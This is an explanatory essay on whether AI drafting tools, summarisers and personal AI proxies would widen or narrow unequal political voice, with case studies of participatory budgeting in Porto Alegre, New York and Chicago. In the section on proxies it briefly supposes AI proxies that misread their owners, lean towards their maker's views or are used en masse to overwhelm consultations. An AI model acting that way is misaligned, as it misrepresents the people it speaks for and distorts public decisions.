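# Would AI in Civic Participation Widen or Narrow Unequal Political Voice?

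## Unequal political voice and the ways AI can enter it

Political voice is what citizens tell their government about their needs and preferences by voting, writing to officials, commenting on plans, speaking at meetings, protesting and giving money to campaigns. In every democracy, people with more education, income and occupational standing do these things more often than people with less. Unequal political voice is the systematic difference between social groups in how often they express preferences to government and how much those preferences count.

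The difference matters because officials act partly on what reaches them. Around 1990 the American political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady surveyed more than 15,000 people and then interviewed 2,517 of them at length, summarising the results in The American Prospect. Disadvantaged respondents, who had low family incomes and no schooling beyond high school, sent on average less than a quarter as many political messages as advantaged ones. None of the disadvantaged people who took a position on poverty, jobs, housing or health asked government to do less. Advantaged people disagreed among themselves, but they were so much more active that officials received more messages from them calling for cuts in social programmes than from disadvantaged people calling for expansion.

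AI could affect unequal political voice because participation takes effort, and a language model can now do much of the work, such as reading a long planning document, drafting a letter, or even taking positions in a person's name. Easier participation could bring in people who have stayed out, but it could also give more voice to those who already take part.

### Why some people take part more than others

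The best-known explanation is the resource model, which Brady, Verba and Schlozman (1995) proposed in *Beyond SES* to describe how socio-economic status (SES) leads to political activity. Participation takes time, money and civic skills, which are the communication and organisational abilities that politics requires, such as writing a clear letter or running a meeting. People learn some of these skills early in life and keep practising them as adults at work, in associations, and in churches and synagogues. A warehouse worker may get none of the practice that an office manager gets every week.

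In the 1990 data, free time, unlike money, had no relation to income; it depended on whether someone had a job, a working spouse or small children. Among campaign volunteers, people in the lowest income group gave four hours a week more than people in the highest, but among donors, the highest group gave nearly 14 times as much as the lowest. Because nobody has more than 24 hours in a day, participation that takes time stays fairly open to people of all incomes, unlike participation that takes money.

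Political participation also depends on being asked. Organisations do much of the asking, since members meet others who invite them to sign petitions, attend meetings or write to officials. Members also practise civic skills, even in organisations that have nothing to do with politics. But better-off people join more. In both 1967 and 1990, Americans at the top of the income ladder were three times as likely as those at the bottom to be active members of an organisation. Among people receiving veterans' benefits, 35 percent belonged to an organisation concerned with their programme, compared with 2 percent of welfare recipients and zero percent of food stamp recipients. Churches are a partial exception, since they teach skills and recruit members on fairly equal terms. On the whole, though, being asked adds to existing advantage, because recruiters look for people who already have the means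 to be effective (Verba, 2003, *Would the Dream of Political Equality Turn out to Be a Nightmare?*).

Verba separates people who cannot take part in politics from those who choose not to. On this view, a parent who misses a town meeting because she can't afford a babysitter has lost something that democracy owes her, unlike a neighbour who stays home to watch a favourite television programme. In practice the two groups are hard to tell apart. In *Inequalities of Political Voice*, a memo for an American Political Science Association task force, Schlozman, Page and colleagues warn against reading silence as contentment, since organising a group takes money, skills and connections that poorer groups often lack. The distinction matters for AI because a tool that writes letters helps people who cannot write one but does little for those who don't want to.

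### Demanding forms are the most unequal

Drawing on this research, Arend Lijphart argued in *The Problem of Low and Unequal Voter Turnout* (1998) that inequality is greater in forms of participation that are more intensive and involve fewer people. In the 1990 data, Americans in the bottom fifth by family income were about three-fifths as likely to vote as those in the top tenth, half as likely to contact an official, a third as likely to join in informal community work and a tenth as likely to make a campaign donation.

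A representation ratio puts such differences on one scale by dividing a group's share of participants by its share of the population, so that 1 means proportional. Using the group's share of activity instead also captures how much each person does. The ratios below use the 1990 figures to compare the 3 percent of people with family incomes above $125,000 and the 19 percent with less than $15,000.

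| Activity | Richest 3%: share of activity | Ratio | Poorest 19%: share of activity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 4% | 1.3 | 14% | 0.7 |
| Protests attended | 5% | 1.7 | 12% | 0.6 |
| Contacts with officials | 6% | 2.0 | 12% | 0.6 |
| Hours in campaigns | 8% | 2.7 | 13% | 0.7 |
| Money to campaigns | 35% | 11.7 | 2% | 0.1 |

Lijphart's rule fits the top of the income scale well. At the bottom, the ratios hardly change across forms of participation, except for forms that involve money. The more demanding forms therefore differ from voting mainly in how much more the richest participate than everyone else.

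Voting can be more or less unequal, depending on the rules. In the last Dutch parliamentary election under compulsory voting, in 1967, turnout ran from 93 percent in the least educated group to about 97 percent in the two most educated. In the first election after the Netherlands abolished the duty in 1970, it was about 70 percent in the two least educated groups and 87 percent in the most educated, so the gap had grown from about 4 points to 17. In *Unequal Political Participation Worldwide*, Gallego compared 36 countries and found that the link between education and turnout varies a great deal, largely with institutions that make voting easier or harder. Governments therefore partly control friction, meaning the time, skill, money or trouble that taking part requires.

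Lijphart thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to equalise the intensive forms of participation, and wanted near-universal voting as a counterweight. A public consultation is one of these intensive forms. It is a formal invitation to comment on a proposed decision, and the authority must consider the comments but need not follow them. Responding is voluntary, and a useful response takes reading and writing, which language models do well.

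### What happens when a new channel opens

The resource model describes what people bring to politics, while research on public administration examines what procedures require of them. This research sorts those requirements into three costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service or procedure exists and how it works. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, deadlines and formal prose. Psychological costs are the stress and indignity of repeated contact with a bureaucracy. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) shows how AI agents could lower each of them. An agent can put rules into plain language and watch for entitlements its user has never heard of. It can fill in forms, attach the right documents and track deadlines. It can also keep the whole history of a case, so that the user doesn't have to repeat it to each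 new official.

So far AI has mostly reduced one compliance burden, writing. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand for government services that officials or reputable third parties attribute to AI. In almost all of them, a model wrote the text and a person did the rest by hand. This helps people quite a lot if they hear about a consultation, for example through a residents' association that forwards the link, but does nothing for those who never hear about it.

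There are two competing predictions about what happens when participation gets easier. On the mobilisation view, a new channel brings in new people. The Society Pages' *digital dualism in politics* (2016) names young people, women, and people with less education and income as the groups that online politics might reach. On the normalisation view, which many researchers call reinforcement, people who already participate do more.

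For the internet, the evidence leans towards normalisation. Oser and Boulianne (2020), in *Using digital media reinforces inequalities in political participation*, analysed all 38 available studies from 1982 to 2017 that had surveyed people in repeated waves, a design that helps to show which behaviour came first. Political participation led to later digital media use more strongly than the other way round, and the effect was stronger when more than six months separated the waves. This shows that active people take up new channels, but it does not directly measure the gap between rich and poor. Schlozman, Verba and Brady (2011), in *Who Speaks?*, come closer to measuring that gap with a representative American survey from August 2008. They found little sign that the internet had changed how far participation follows class, even after allowing for better-off people being online more often.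 Young adults did catch up somewhat, because they were comfortable with the technology.

Newer European data give mobilisation slightly more support. *Who Gets a Voice Online?* (Sanarico, 2026) uses a 2021 survey of 17,953 people aged 15 to 30 in all 27 EU countries. Family resources strongly predicted voting and informal activity but were a weaker and less consistent predictor of online participation. However, much online political activity is expression, such as posting and sharing, which no authority has to consider, so the same pattern may not hold for formal consultations.

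The internet is also an imperfect precedent for AI. It made letters cheaper to send, but citizens still had to write them, so writing skill, which poorer people had less chance to practise, mattered as much as before. A language model supplies that skill. This is the best reason to expect a different result from AI, but it applies only to people who know there is something to write about and think it worth the trouble.

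### Two measures that can disagree

Deciding between mobilisation and normalisation requires a measure of inequality, and the obvious measures can lead to opposite conclusions. The participation gap is the percentage-point difference between two groups' participation rates. Comparing representation ratios shows how many times better represented one group is than the other.

Suppose a town has 1,000 well-resourced residents and 1,000 poorer ones, and 200 of the first group and 50 of the second respond to a consultation. The participation rates are 20 and 5 percent, a gap of 15 points. The representation ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, so the well-resourced group is four times as well represented. The town then offers an AI drafting tool, and the number of respondents rises to 300 in the first group and 100 in the second. The participation rates are now 30 and 10 percent, so the gap has grown to 20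 points. But the representation ratios have moved to 1.5 and 0.5, which makes the well-resourced group only three times as well represented.

Both statements are correct. The ratio fell because poorer participation doubled while resourced participation rose by half. The gap grew because the resourced group gained ten points and the poorer group gained five. With these starting rates and a ten-point gain for the resourced group, the ratio falls and the gap grows whenever the poorer group gains between 2.5 and 10 points. This range is wider when the poorer group's starting rate is lower, and poorer groups usually start low.

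Which number deserves more weight depends on how the authority uses the responses. If it counts them, the better-resourced group's lead has grown from 150 people to 200. If it looks at the mix of respondents, poorer residents' share has risen from a fifth to a quarter. If it reads for problems it didn't know about, it may care most that it now has 100 accounts from poorer residents instead of 50. Lijphart encountered the same ambiguity in Austria, where turnout had fallen about 10 points from above 95 percent, which also meant roughly three times as many non-voters. An evaluation that reports only one figure can make the same tool look like a success or a failure, depending on the figure.

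### Three roles for AI

AI can enter this process at different points, with different effects on equality. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a handbook on the subject, describes chapters on each of the roles below.

AI can act as a drafter, helping a citizen put a case into words. In his chapter, Serge Sharoff observes that public debate favours people who already know the right vocabulary and forms of argument, and asks how a language model could turn everyday experience into a clear argument. An AI-written submission is a comment, objection or complaint that a language model drafts and a person sends in their own name. The person still has to notice the issue, hold a view and send the submission.

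AI can also summarise or mediate, usually for the authority or for a group in discussion. It can condense thousands of comments, find contradictions or propose wording that many people could accept. This requires nothing from participants, who may never see it, but it can still change whose points are kept, because a summary of the most common themes will tend to drop points that only a few people raised.

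An AI proxy goes furthest, because it states positions, deliberates or votes on behalf of a particular person, possibly without that person reading anything. It could save all the time that participation takes, which no drafting tool does. It might also say something its owner would not have said, which is rarely a concern when someone signs their own letter.

### The argument over proxies

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, point out that parties offer bundles of policies. Bundles spare voters the work of judging every proposal, but there may be no bundle that suits a given voter. Under augmented democracy, an idea César Hidalgo has long promoted, each citizen could train a personal software agent, or proxy, to do that work, and so express preferences on each proposal. Gudiño and colleagues think that competition among many model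 suppliers reduces the risk of any one of them manipulating the result. They also warn that models may represent some people badly, especially groups that write little of the training text, such as remote communities without internet access.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) argues that direct democracy can be inequitable because less affluent groups vote less often, and that this barrier would shrink or even disappear if everyone had equal access to an AI proxy. The proxy would learn a person's views, answer where the record was clear and ask where it was not. Ballots could then carry hundreds of questions, with more choices than yes and no. The essay warns that the scheme would fail if proxies misread their owners, leaned towards the views of the company that built them, or were hacked. The most serious concern it raises is that people form political convictions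 by discussing and arguing, so citizens who leave that to a machine may end up with fewer convictions to represent.

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, doubt that people will have equal access to AI agents. They sort the possible disparities into availability (whether a person can get and use an agent at all), quality (how capable and reliable it is, and which systems it can connect to) and quantity (how many agents a person can run). Companies already charge more for stronger models and faster answers, and people with no other source of help rely more on whatever agent they have and are more exposed to its mistakes. They argue that agents differ from earlier technology in two ways. One user can delegate to many agents at once, which is closer to directing a workforce than to owning a better tool, and agents can compete directly against each other. Well-funded actors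 could use large numbers of agents to overwhelm a public consultation.

Sharp and colleagues do not treat this outcome as fixed. Agents provided as a public good could fill in forms and pursue entitlements for people who now can't get through the paperwork. If the gains from extra capability taper off, a cheap agent may be good enough for most purposes. Chatbots that work in ordinary language have also spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries, and further than more technical AI tools did.

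The disagreement is about whether AI proxies will be distributed more like time or more like money. If each person has one adequate proxy, proxies will resemble hours in the day, which people have in roughly equal amounts and cannot accumulate. If people can buy better proxies, or a thousand of them, proxies will resemble campaign donations, the most unequal form of participation. The outcome depends largely on the rules of each process. An election gives each person one vote, however many agents helped to choose it, but most consultations have no such limit.

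### Where a gap can open or close

Verba described political equality as a chain: an equal right to participate, equal capacity to use that right, equal actual voice, an equal hearing from officials, and an equal response from them. AI adds links to this chain, and a gap between groups can open or close at four points.

Uptake is who has, accepts and uses an AI tool. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1 percent of requests to Google's Gemini concern dealings with government, which is a lot of people given the size of the service. The figure doesn't show whether these people used to stay silent. Low uptake can reflect price, lack of skill or a decision to avoid the technology.

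Fidelity is how closely an AI proxy speaks and votes as the person would have. It is likely to be worse for people who have taken little part in politics, because they leave less for a model to learn from. Schlozman and colleagues report in their task force memo that poorer and less educated respondents more often answer "don't know" in surveys, which makes the public look less favourable to redistribution than it is. Lijphart thought that non-voters' answers about how they would have voted were a poor guide to their real interests, since nobody had mobilised them or given them reason to work out a position. A proxy that copied such answers perfectly could still serve the person badly.

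Influence is how far a participant or AI proxy moves the collective decision towards its position. Two groups with equal numbers of faithful proxies can still have unequal influence if one group's proxies argue better or if the procedure rewards persistence.

Treatment is how the authority counts, filters, summarises or discards what it receives. Verba remarked that research on how officials receive messages lagged behind research on who sends them, and AI makes that gap more serious. An agency with too many submissions can quickly charge fees, limit numbers or require people to appear in person. Hiring staff or redesigning its process takes longer. The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work against most surges, but often to make access less equal.

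Disadvantages at these points compound. As a rough illustration, a group that reaches 80 percent of another group's level at each of the four ends up with about 41 percent of its effective voice (0.8⁴). A bad decision at the last point can also undo gains made at the earlier ones. In the town with 300 resourced and 100 poorer respondents, suppose that 100 of the first group and 80 of the second used the AI tool, because poorer residents had more need of it. If the authority then throws out every response that looks machine-written, 200 resourced and 20 poorer respondents remain. The gap is 18 points and the resourced group is ten times as well represented, so by both measures the town is more unequal than before anyone had the tool.

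## Participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre

Participatory budgeting is a process in which residents propose and choose how to spend part of a public budget. Porto Alegre, the capital of the southern Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, started it in 1989. By 2013, about 2,700 governments around the world had introduced some version of it, according to *Porto Alegre* (Abers, Brandão and colleagues, 2018). The city is an exception to Lijphart's rule that more demanding forms of participation are more unequal. Participating took up evenings, sometimes for months, but poor residents took part at higher rates than better-off ones.

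In the 1990s Porto Alegre had about 1.3 million people, almost a third of them in slums and other irregular housing. Before 1989, a neighbourhood that wanted a paved street usually asked a city councillor, who expected something in return. In Baiocchi's *Participation, Activism, and Politics*, one resident recalls that people sometimes sat in a councillor's waiting area for more than a day. The Workers' Party, a left-wing party with roots in unions and neighbourhood movements, won the 1988 city election after promising to give residents power over spending.

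Only 720 people took part in Porto Alegre's first attempt at participatory budgeting in 1989, and the government could not carry out their requests because salaries took up 98 percent of the city's revenue (Müller and Fedozzi, *Democratização e desdemocratização na metrópole de Porto Alegre*, 2024). Tax reform and a more generous federal constitution then increased that revenue. The share of the budget available for investment rose from 2 percent in 1989 to nearly 20 percent in 1994, and attendance grew to more than 17,000 by 2002.

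### The yearly cycle

The rules changed often, but the cycle of the late 1990s is the best documented. In March, City Hall held an open assembly in each of the city's 16 regions. Officials reported on the previous year's works, the mayor answered questions, and residents began choosing delegates.

Each region got delegates according to attendance: one for every 10 of the first 100 people, one for every 20 of the next 150, one for every 30 of the 150 after that, and one for every 40 beyond. An assembly of 520 people therefore had 26 delegates, and a neighbourhood association that brought 47 of them had two. The declining rate limited the advantage of a large crowd, so 1,000 people earned a region fewer than four times as many delegates as 100 did.

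The delegates then met every week or two for several months, usually forty to sixty of them in each region. Municipal staff explained what was technically possible, and the delegates ranked the neighbourhoods' proposals for each type of work, such as paving or sewers. Around June, a second assembly approved the region's priorities and elected two members to the Municipal Budget Council. From 1994, assemblies on citywide themes such as transport and health also elected members.

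The budget council met at least weekly, set priorities for the whole city and divided the investment money among the regions. The elected legislature still had to pass the budget. The Workers' Party had no majority there, but the budget usually passed without major changes because residents lobbied legislators in person. City Hall then printed a booklet of all the approved projects, so anyone could check whether a promised street had been paved.

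### Why poor districts had a reason to turn out

For each service, the council gave every region one to four points on each of three criteria, then gave each region a share of the money in proportion to its total points.

| Points | Residents lacking the service | Region's population | Region's ranking of the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 25% | Under 50,000 | Fourth or lower |
| 2 | 26–50% | 50,000–99,999 | Third |
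| 3 | 51–75% | 100,000–199,999 | Second |
| 4 | 76–100% | 200,000 or more | First |

Suppose 80 percent of people in Nordeste, the poorest region, lacked paved streets, compared with 10 percent in Centro, the downtown region, and both regions ranked paving first. Nordeste, with 28,518 people, would score 4 for need, 1 for population and 4 for priority, a total of 9. Centro, with 266,896 people, would score 1, 4 and 4, also a total of 9. The two regions would get the same sum, so Nordeste would get more than nine times as much per resident. If Centro ranked paving fourth, Nordeste would get 14 times as much per resident. Baiocchi notes that Nordeste received money every year whatever the participants decided.

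An early version of the criteria rewarded regions for popular mobilisation, but the city later replaced that criterion with need, so a wealthy, well-organised region could not take a poor region's money by turning out more people. Turnout still mattered within each region because it determined how many delegates each neighbourhood had when they ranked the projects. Streets in Nordeste competed with one another for money that the formula had largely reserved for them, and residents could improve their street's chances by bringing more neighbours.

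The agenda also favoured the poor. Marquetti, Schonerwald da Silva and Campbell (2012), in *Participatory Economic Democracy in Action*, note that the middle class already had most of the services on offer, such as sewers and paving, so it had less to gain from the meetings. The process did little to make taking part easier, but it gave poor residents more reason to do so.

### Who attended

In 1998 Baiocchi and CIDADE, a local NGO, surveyed a random sample of about 10 percent of the people at that year's first assemblies and compared them with the city's population. Interviewers helped anyone who had trouble with the written form. Roughly a third of participants came from households earning at least five times the minimum wage, compared with 55 percent citywide, a representation ratio of about 0.6. Just over 60 percent of participants had no schooling beyond the eighth grade, versus 55 percent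 of residents.

CIDADE's 2002 survey shows participants' incomes at each level of the process. The table uses figures from Marquetti and colleagues, with representation ratios in brackets.

| Monthly household income | City households | Assemblies | Delegates | Budget council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 minimum wages | 22.7% | 39.4% (1.7) | 23.7% (1.0) | 21.7% (1.0) |
| 2 to 4 minimum wages | 20.8% | 29.9% (1.4) | 31.8% (1.5) | 28.3% (1.4) |
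| Above 4 minimum wages | 56.5% | 30.7% (0.5) | 44.5% (0.8) | 50.0% (0.9) |

Poor people were most overrepresented in the open assemblies. On the council, the lowest income group had roughly its proportional share. The size of the overrepresentation in the assemblies depends on the estimate of the city's low-income population. Abers and colleagues put the share of residents below two minimum wages at 11.4 percent, so this group's share of assembly participants in 1998 was 2.7 times its share of the population. They also note that the very poorest people were underrepresented, probably because they lacked time and information.

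Education affected who reached the council more than income did. In 1998, people with no more than eight years of schooling were about 60 percent of participants but only 18 percent of the council. Women were about half of participants and 35 percent of the council. By 2012, women made up 61.1 percent of assembly participants, compared with about 55 percent of the city's adults, according to the survey series in Fedozzi, Furtado and colleagues' *Orçamento Participativo de Porto Alegre* (2013). Women's share of council seats also rose, from about a tenth at the start to around 45 percent by the second decade.

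### Who spoke, and who came back

In the 1998 survey, participants reported how often they spoke at meetings, and there was no gap by income or schooling. Women's odds of speaking were about 28 percent lower than men's, but the difference was no longer significant once Baiocchi took years of participation into account. Baiocchi also attended meetings in three districts over a year and a half and saw no pattern of women or less educated people speaking less or giving way to educated men.

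Baiocchi credits the teaching built into the process for this change. Facilitators drew on the popular education methods of Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator who worked with poor adults, and participants spent many meetings on rules and technical criteria. One councillor with only a few years of schooling said he used to wait for people with degrees to suggest an idea before he joined in, and gradually learned how the process worked. The teaching probably explains some of the change, but a single survey cannot separate learning from selection. Women who found the meetings intimidating may have stopped coming, leaving the more confident ones among the veterans.

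The results on who was elected delegate have a similar weakness. Less educated people had about 39 percent lower odds of election, but the gap fell to 19 percent and was no longer statistically significant once Baiocchi adjusted for experience, ties to associations and type of work. Education therefore seems to have affected election largely through those factors. Women's odds were 41 percent lower than men's before the adjustment and 38 percent lower after it. The adjusted gap just misses the usual threshold for significance, but it is barely smaller, so experience does not explain much of women's disadvantage. Several women told Baiocchi that evening meetings were hard to combine with housework and childcare.

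Experience could help only people who returned. Wampler's *A Guide to Participatory Budgeting*, published by the World Bank, reports surveys in which 54.5 percent of participants in Belo Horizonte and 49.5 percent in Betim, two other Brazilian cities, had taken part only once. Wampler worries that little public learning can happen where so few people stay. In Porto Alegre, participation was high, but a core of activists came back every year. Limits on repeated terms were meant to spread the elected posts around, though Wampler suspects that a small group may have rotated them. Across six surveys from 1995 to 2009, Fedozzi and colleagues found that an average of 42.4 percent of attendees were there for the first time.

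Someone who came once to support a sewer project counted as much towards the neighbourhood's number of delegates as a long-time participant did. The drawback was that the longer negotiations fell to a smaller and better educated group.

### Effects on spending and services

Marquetti and colleagues compared 3,323 projects that the city completed or started between 1990 and 2004 with average incomes in the 16 regions. Poorer regions received more projects and more money per resident. The city laid about 948,000 square metres of new paving in 1996, up from 290,000 in 1988. Estimates of sewer coverage differ. Baiocchi reports a rise from 46 to 98 percent of homes, while Marquetti and colleagues report a rise from 70 to 83 percent.

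Basic sanitation was a top priority in most years of the 1990s and then stopped being one, apparently because the city had largely dealt with it. Housing stayed at or near the top after 2000, so requests made through the budget did not always solve the problem. Total investment was less than 2 percent of the city's economy. The poorest fifth's share of income fell from 2.6 percent in 1991 to 1.9 percent in 2000, even as their streets and drains improved.

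According to Shareable, a 2008 World Bank study concluded that participatory budgeting helped to reduce poverty in Brazilian cities that introduced it before 1996. Those cities may have differed in other ways too, especially in who governed them. In Porto Alegre, it is similarly hard to separate the effects of participatory budgeting from those of the new governing party, because the budgeting began when the party took office.

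### Design, party or neighbourhood movements?

In the first year, districts with strong neighbourhood associations had higher turnout. Baiocchi found that in every later year, a district's poverty predicted its turnout but the strength of its associations did not. City Hall had opened the assemblies to individuals over the objections of some associations, partly to stop those groups from monopolising the process. The number of neighbourhood associations then grew from about 240 in 1986 to 540 in 1998, and roughly half of the 104 regular activists Baiocchi surveyed had entered associational life through the budget, so organisation was partly a result of participation. Associations and district councils still did much of the recruiting, since poorer people mostly heard about the meetings face to face through them.

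A sympathetic party was not enough either. São Paulo had a Workers' Party government and neighbourhood movements at least as strong as Porto Alegre's, but the party lost office there after one term. Viamão and Alvorada, commuter towns beside Porto Alegre with a fraction of its revenue per head, elected Workers' Party mayors but failed to sustain attendance, although some small towns with similar budgets did. Porto Alegre had much more to offer. From 1996 to 1998 it allocated $201 per resident through the process, according to Wampler, compared with $42 in Belo Horizonte and $11 in Recife, and it delivered nearly everything it had promised.

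The most convincing explanation combines these factors. The formula directed money to poor districts, the governing party supplied the money and did the work, and associations told people that it was worth coming. Making participation easier without such rewards achieved little. When the city opened an online version in 2001, 593 people used it, and by 2003 the number had fallen to 51. Müller and Fedozzi report that elected councillors resisted it because they feared unfair competition with people who did the work in person. The trial was small and took place when few poor households were online, unlike the online budget voting that the surrounding state introduced later.

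Some scholars argue that participatory institutions can only reproduce the advantages of the middle class, who are more comfortable with official language and have more time for meetings. *Can participatory democracy become "inclusive"?* (García-Espín, 2024) tests this claim against cases from several countries. In Bologna in the late 1970s, unions, neighbourhood associations and youth groups brought working-class residents into new district assemblies, some to support local policies and others to fight them. In São Paulo, quotas put more members of marginalised groups on the bodies that set budget priorities, and those bodies approved measures that affected these groups. In India, by contrast, some local development assemblies had little appeal for poor farmers because land tenure was off the agenda.

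These cases show that the reproduction of inequality is not inevitable, though not that inclusion is common. García-Espín finds that gains in inclusion tend to be small, depend on parties and movements, and fade with cycles of protest and elections.

### When political support weakened

The decline began while the Workers' Party was still in office. Federal transfers fell, the city ran into financial trouble, and the share of approved projects it carried out dropped from an average of 96 percent up to 2000 to 75 percent in 2001–2004. The party lost the 2004 election to José Fogaça, who had promised to keep the popular budget process. In 2005–2008 the city carried out only 36 percent of approved projects.

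The new government kept the assemblies but moved their management out of the mayor's office and split it among three agencies. It gave priority to partnerships with businesses and community groups. Later, preparations for the 2014 football World Cup brought in large federally funded projects that had not come from the assemblies. In 2013 the city budgeted for a federal loan of 403 million reais for World Cup works, compared with 174 million for that year's participatory investment plan. The city also abolished term limits for budget council members, and one researcher told Abers and colleagues that community oligarchies allied with politicians had captured the process.

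Attendance at first fell along with project delivery, declining from its 2002 peak until 2006. It then recovered to 16,721 in 2012, close to the peak, and surveys up to 2009 still found that most participants were poorer and less educated than the city as a whole. The representation ratio had changed little since the 1990s. But the meetings now decided a much smaller part of what the city built, so poor residents had less influence even though their presence had not declined. In March 2017 a new mayor, Nelson Marchezan Júnior, suspended the process for two years. The city's current four-year plan, *Plano Plurianual (PPA) 2026-2029*, still lists the participatory budget as one of the ways the city will listen to residents.

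## Participatory budgeting in New York and Chicago

Participatory budgeting reached the United States in 2009, when Joe Moore, alderman of Chicago's 49th Ward, let residents decide how to spend $1.3 million of his discretionary infrastructure money. Four New York City council members followed in 2011. Both cities copied Porto Alegre's open assemblies but not its rule of sending more money to the neediest districts. Instead, each participating council member set aside money for their own district, usually about $1 million.

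New York and Chicago followed nearly the same yearly cycle. In autumn, residents proposed projects at neighbourhood assemblies or online. Over the winter, volunteers, called budget delegates in New York and community representatives in Chicago, worked with city agencies to turn the ideas into costed proposals. In spring, residents voted, and the most popular projects won funding until the money ran out. Both cities let non-citizens and teenagers vote. Despite these similarities, researchers found that low-income New Yorkers voted roughly in proportion to their share of the population, while Chicago's voters were better off than their neighbours.

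### Who voted in New York

In the 2014–15 cycle, 24 of New York's 51 council members took part and 51,362 people voted. The table compares these voters with all residents of the participating districts, using figures from the Urban Justice Center's *A People's Budget*. The centre, which does legal work and research for community groups, led the city's evaluation. Representation ratios are in brackets.

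| Group | Residents | Budget voters | Local election voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of colour | 66% | 57% (0.9) | 47% (0.7) |
| Household income under $50,000 | 45% | 44% (1.0) | not given |
| Born outside the US | 38% | 28% (0.7) | not given |

People of colour were underrepresented, but less so than in local elections. Lower-income residents took part almost exactly in proportion to their share of the population, and 30 percent of voters had household incomes of $25,000 or less, according to *A Research and Evaluation Report on Participatory Budgeting in New York City*, a short summary by OIDP, an international network on participatory democracy. Immigrants were the most underrepresented, although they could vote regardless of legal status.

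Twenty-three percent of the voters faced a barrier to voting in ordinary elections, mostly because they were under 18 or were not citizens. About half belonged to no community group. According to *Beyond Inclusion* (Su, 2017), people with incomes of $10,000 or less made up 22 percent of budget voters in one council district in an earlier cycle, compared with 4 percent of voters in the 2009 council election. Su, a political scientist, has sat on the New York steering committee since it began.

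Eligibility was broad from the start. The first rulebook opened the assemblies and project development to anyone over 16 who lived, worked or studied in a district, or had a child at school there. Residents over 18, including undocumented immigrants, could vote. Young people were so enthusiastic at the assemblies that the adults agreed in 2012 to lower the voting age to 16 and the age for the other stages to 14. By 2014–15, some districts let 12-year-olds vote.

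Su reports that organisers also sought out participants, spending most of their limited operating money on contracts with experienced community organisers who worked with particular groups, such as Spanish speakers in East Harlem. They distributed notices, ballots and surveys in nine languages and held assemblies in Haitian Creole and Yiddish in Flatbush, Brooklyn. Many assemblies began with small groups of people who shared a language or were of similar age, so that those who might stay quiet in a large meeting could settle on their ideas first. Other help was patchy. About a third of assemblies offered interpretation or translation and nearly half provided food, but childcare was rare.

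### Who voted in Chicago

Four Chicago wards with about 212,000 residents took part in 2012–13, and 2,574 people voted, about 1.2 percent of residents. *Building a People's Budget* (Crum, Salinas and Weber 2013), an evaluation of the process for the University of Illinois at Chicago, shows a large education gap in the 49th Ward, which accounted for more than half of the votes. People with at least a bachelor's degree were 41 percent of residents and 64 percent of voters, a representation ratio of 1.6. People with no education beyond high school were 24 percent of residents and 7 percent of voters, a ratio of 0.3.

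Latino residents made up 19 percent of budget voters, compared with an estimated 6 percent of voters in the 2010 local election. But Black residents made up only 13 percent of budget voters, compared with an estimated 33 percent in the election. Crum and her co-authors concluded that people of colour and other underrepresented groups took part at about the same rates as in local elections.

Pape and Lim (2019) reached a harsher conclusion in *Beyond the "Usual Suspects"?*. They found that budget voters in Chicago were more often white, college-educated and from higher-income households than both the local population and the city's politically active residents. The second comparison is more damaging because it means that a process meant to reach beyond the "usual suspects" drew a more privileged group than existing politics did.

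Pape and Lim used survey and interview data. According to the university's evaluations, student interns gave participants questionnaires at assemblies, delegate meetings and polling sites, and researchers compared the answers with census data on each ward. The Chicago election board keeps no demographic data on voters in ward elections, so the evaluators applied statewide turnout rates to each ward's population. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from the result, which makes Pape and Lim's comparison with politically active residents particularly useful.

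### The pattern across 46 sites

*Public Spending, by the People* (Hagelskamp, Rinehart and colleagues, 2016), written for the research organisation Public Agenda, pools local evaluations from 46 places in the United States and Canada that held budget votes in 2014–15.

Black residents made up at least their proportional share of survey respondents in nearly all places, and people from lower-income households did in most. Women were overrepresented almost everywhere and made up 62 percent of all respondents. Under-18s and older people were overrepresented in many places. Hispanic residents were underrepresented in most places, and adults aged 18 to 44 were underrepresented in many. People with less formal education were underrepresented in most places, and only 39 percent of all respondents had no college degree.

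These figures mostly describe New York, which had 24 of the 46 sites and 70 percent of the ballots. But the education gap also appears in Chicago's 49th Ward, and it fits the resource model's emphasis on skills. New York's outreach could bring low-income residents to the vote without closing that gap, since someone with a low income, especially a student or pensioner, may well have a degree.

### Proposing, developing and voting

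Many more people vote than do the work that precedes the vote. In New York in 2014–15, 6,127 people attended assemblies and 606 served actively as delegates, fewer than half of those who had signed up. In Chicago's 49th Ward, 75 people volunteered to be representatives in 2012, and 28 were still involved at the time of the vote.

By Lijphart's rule, these volunteers should be the most privileged group. The 49th Ward figures partly agree.

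| 49th Ward, 2012–13 | Residents | Assemblies | Representatives | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or more | 41% | 70% (1.7) | 92% (2.2) | 64% (1.6) |
| Black | 27% | 13% (0.5) | 23% (0.9) | 13% (0.5) |
| Surveys completed | – | 106 | 13 | 1,142 |

Representatives were the most educated group, but their share of Black members was close to that of the ward. With only 13 surveys, 92 percent means 12 people, and two or three more replies could change the result. By contrast, Doherty, Pavel and colleagues (2023), in *Who is Interested in Participating in Participatory Budgeting?*, cite some evidence that people in the laborious planning stages resemble the eligible population, while those who vote are richer, better educated and more likely to own their homes. Pape and Lim likewise found that the privileged voters were not necessarily the most active at other stages, but they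 found little evidence that poorer and minority residents were gaining the civic skills those stages should teach.

The middle stage also decides what voters can choose from. Residents at assemblies start with what their neighbourhood needs, but Su found that delegates, agencies and council staff soon turn to what is eligible and feasible. Residents who know the law, have connections or can write a grant proposal are better at adapting an idea to agency rules. One former facilitator, a lawyer, complained that it was unfair that she could ask a nonprofit to find her a free law firm when others could not.

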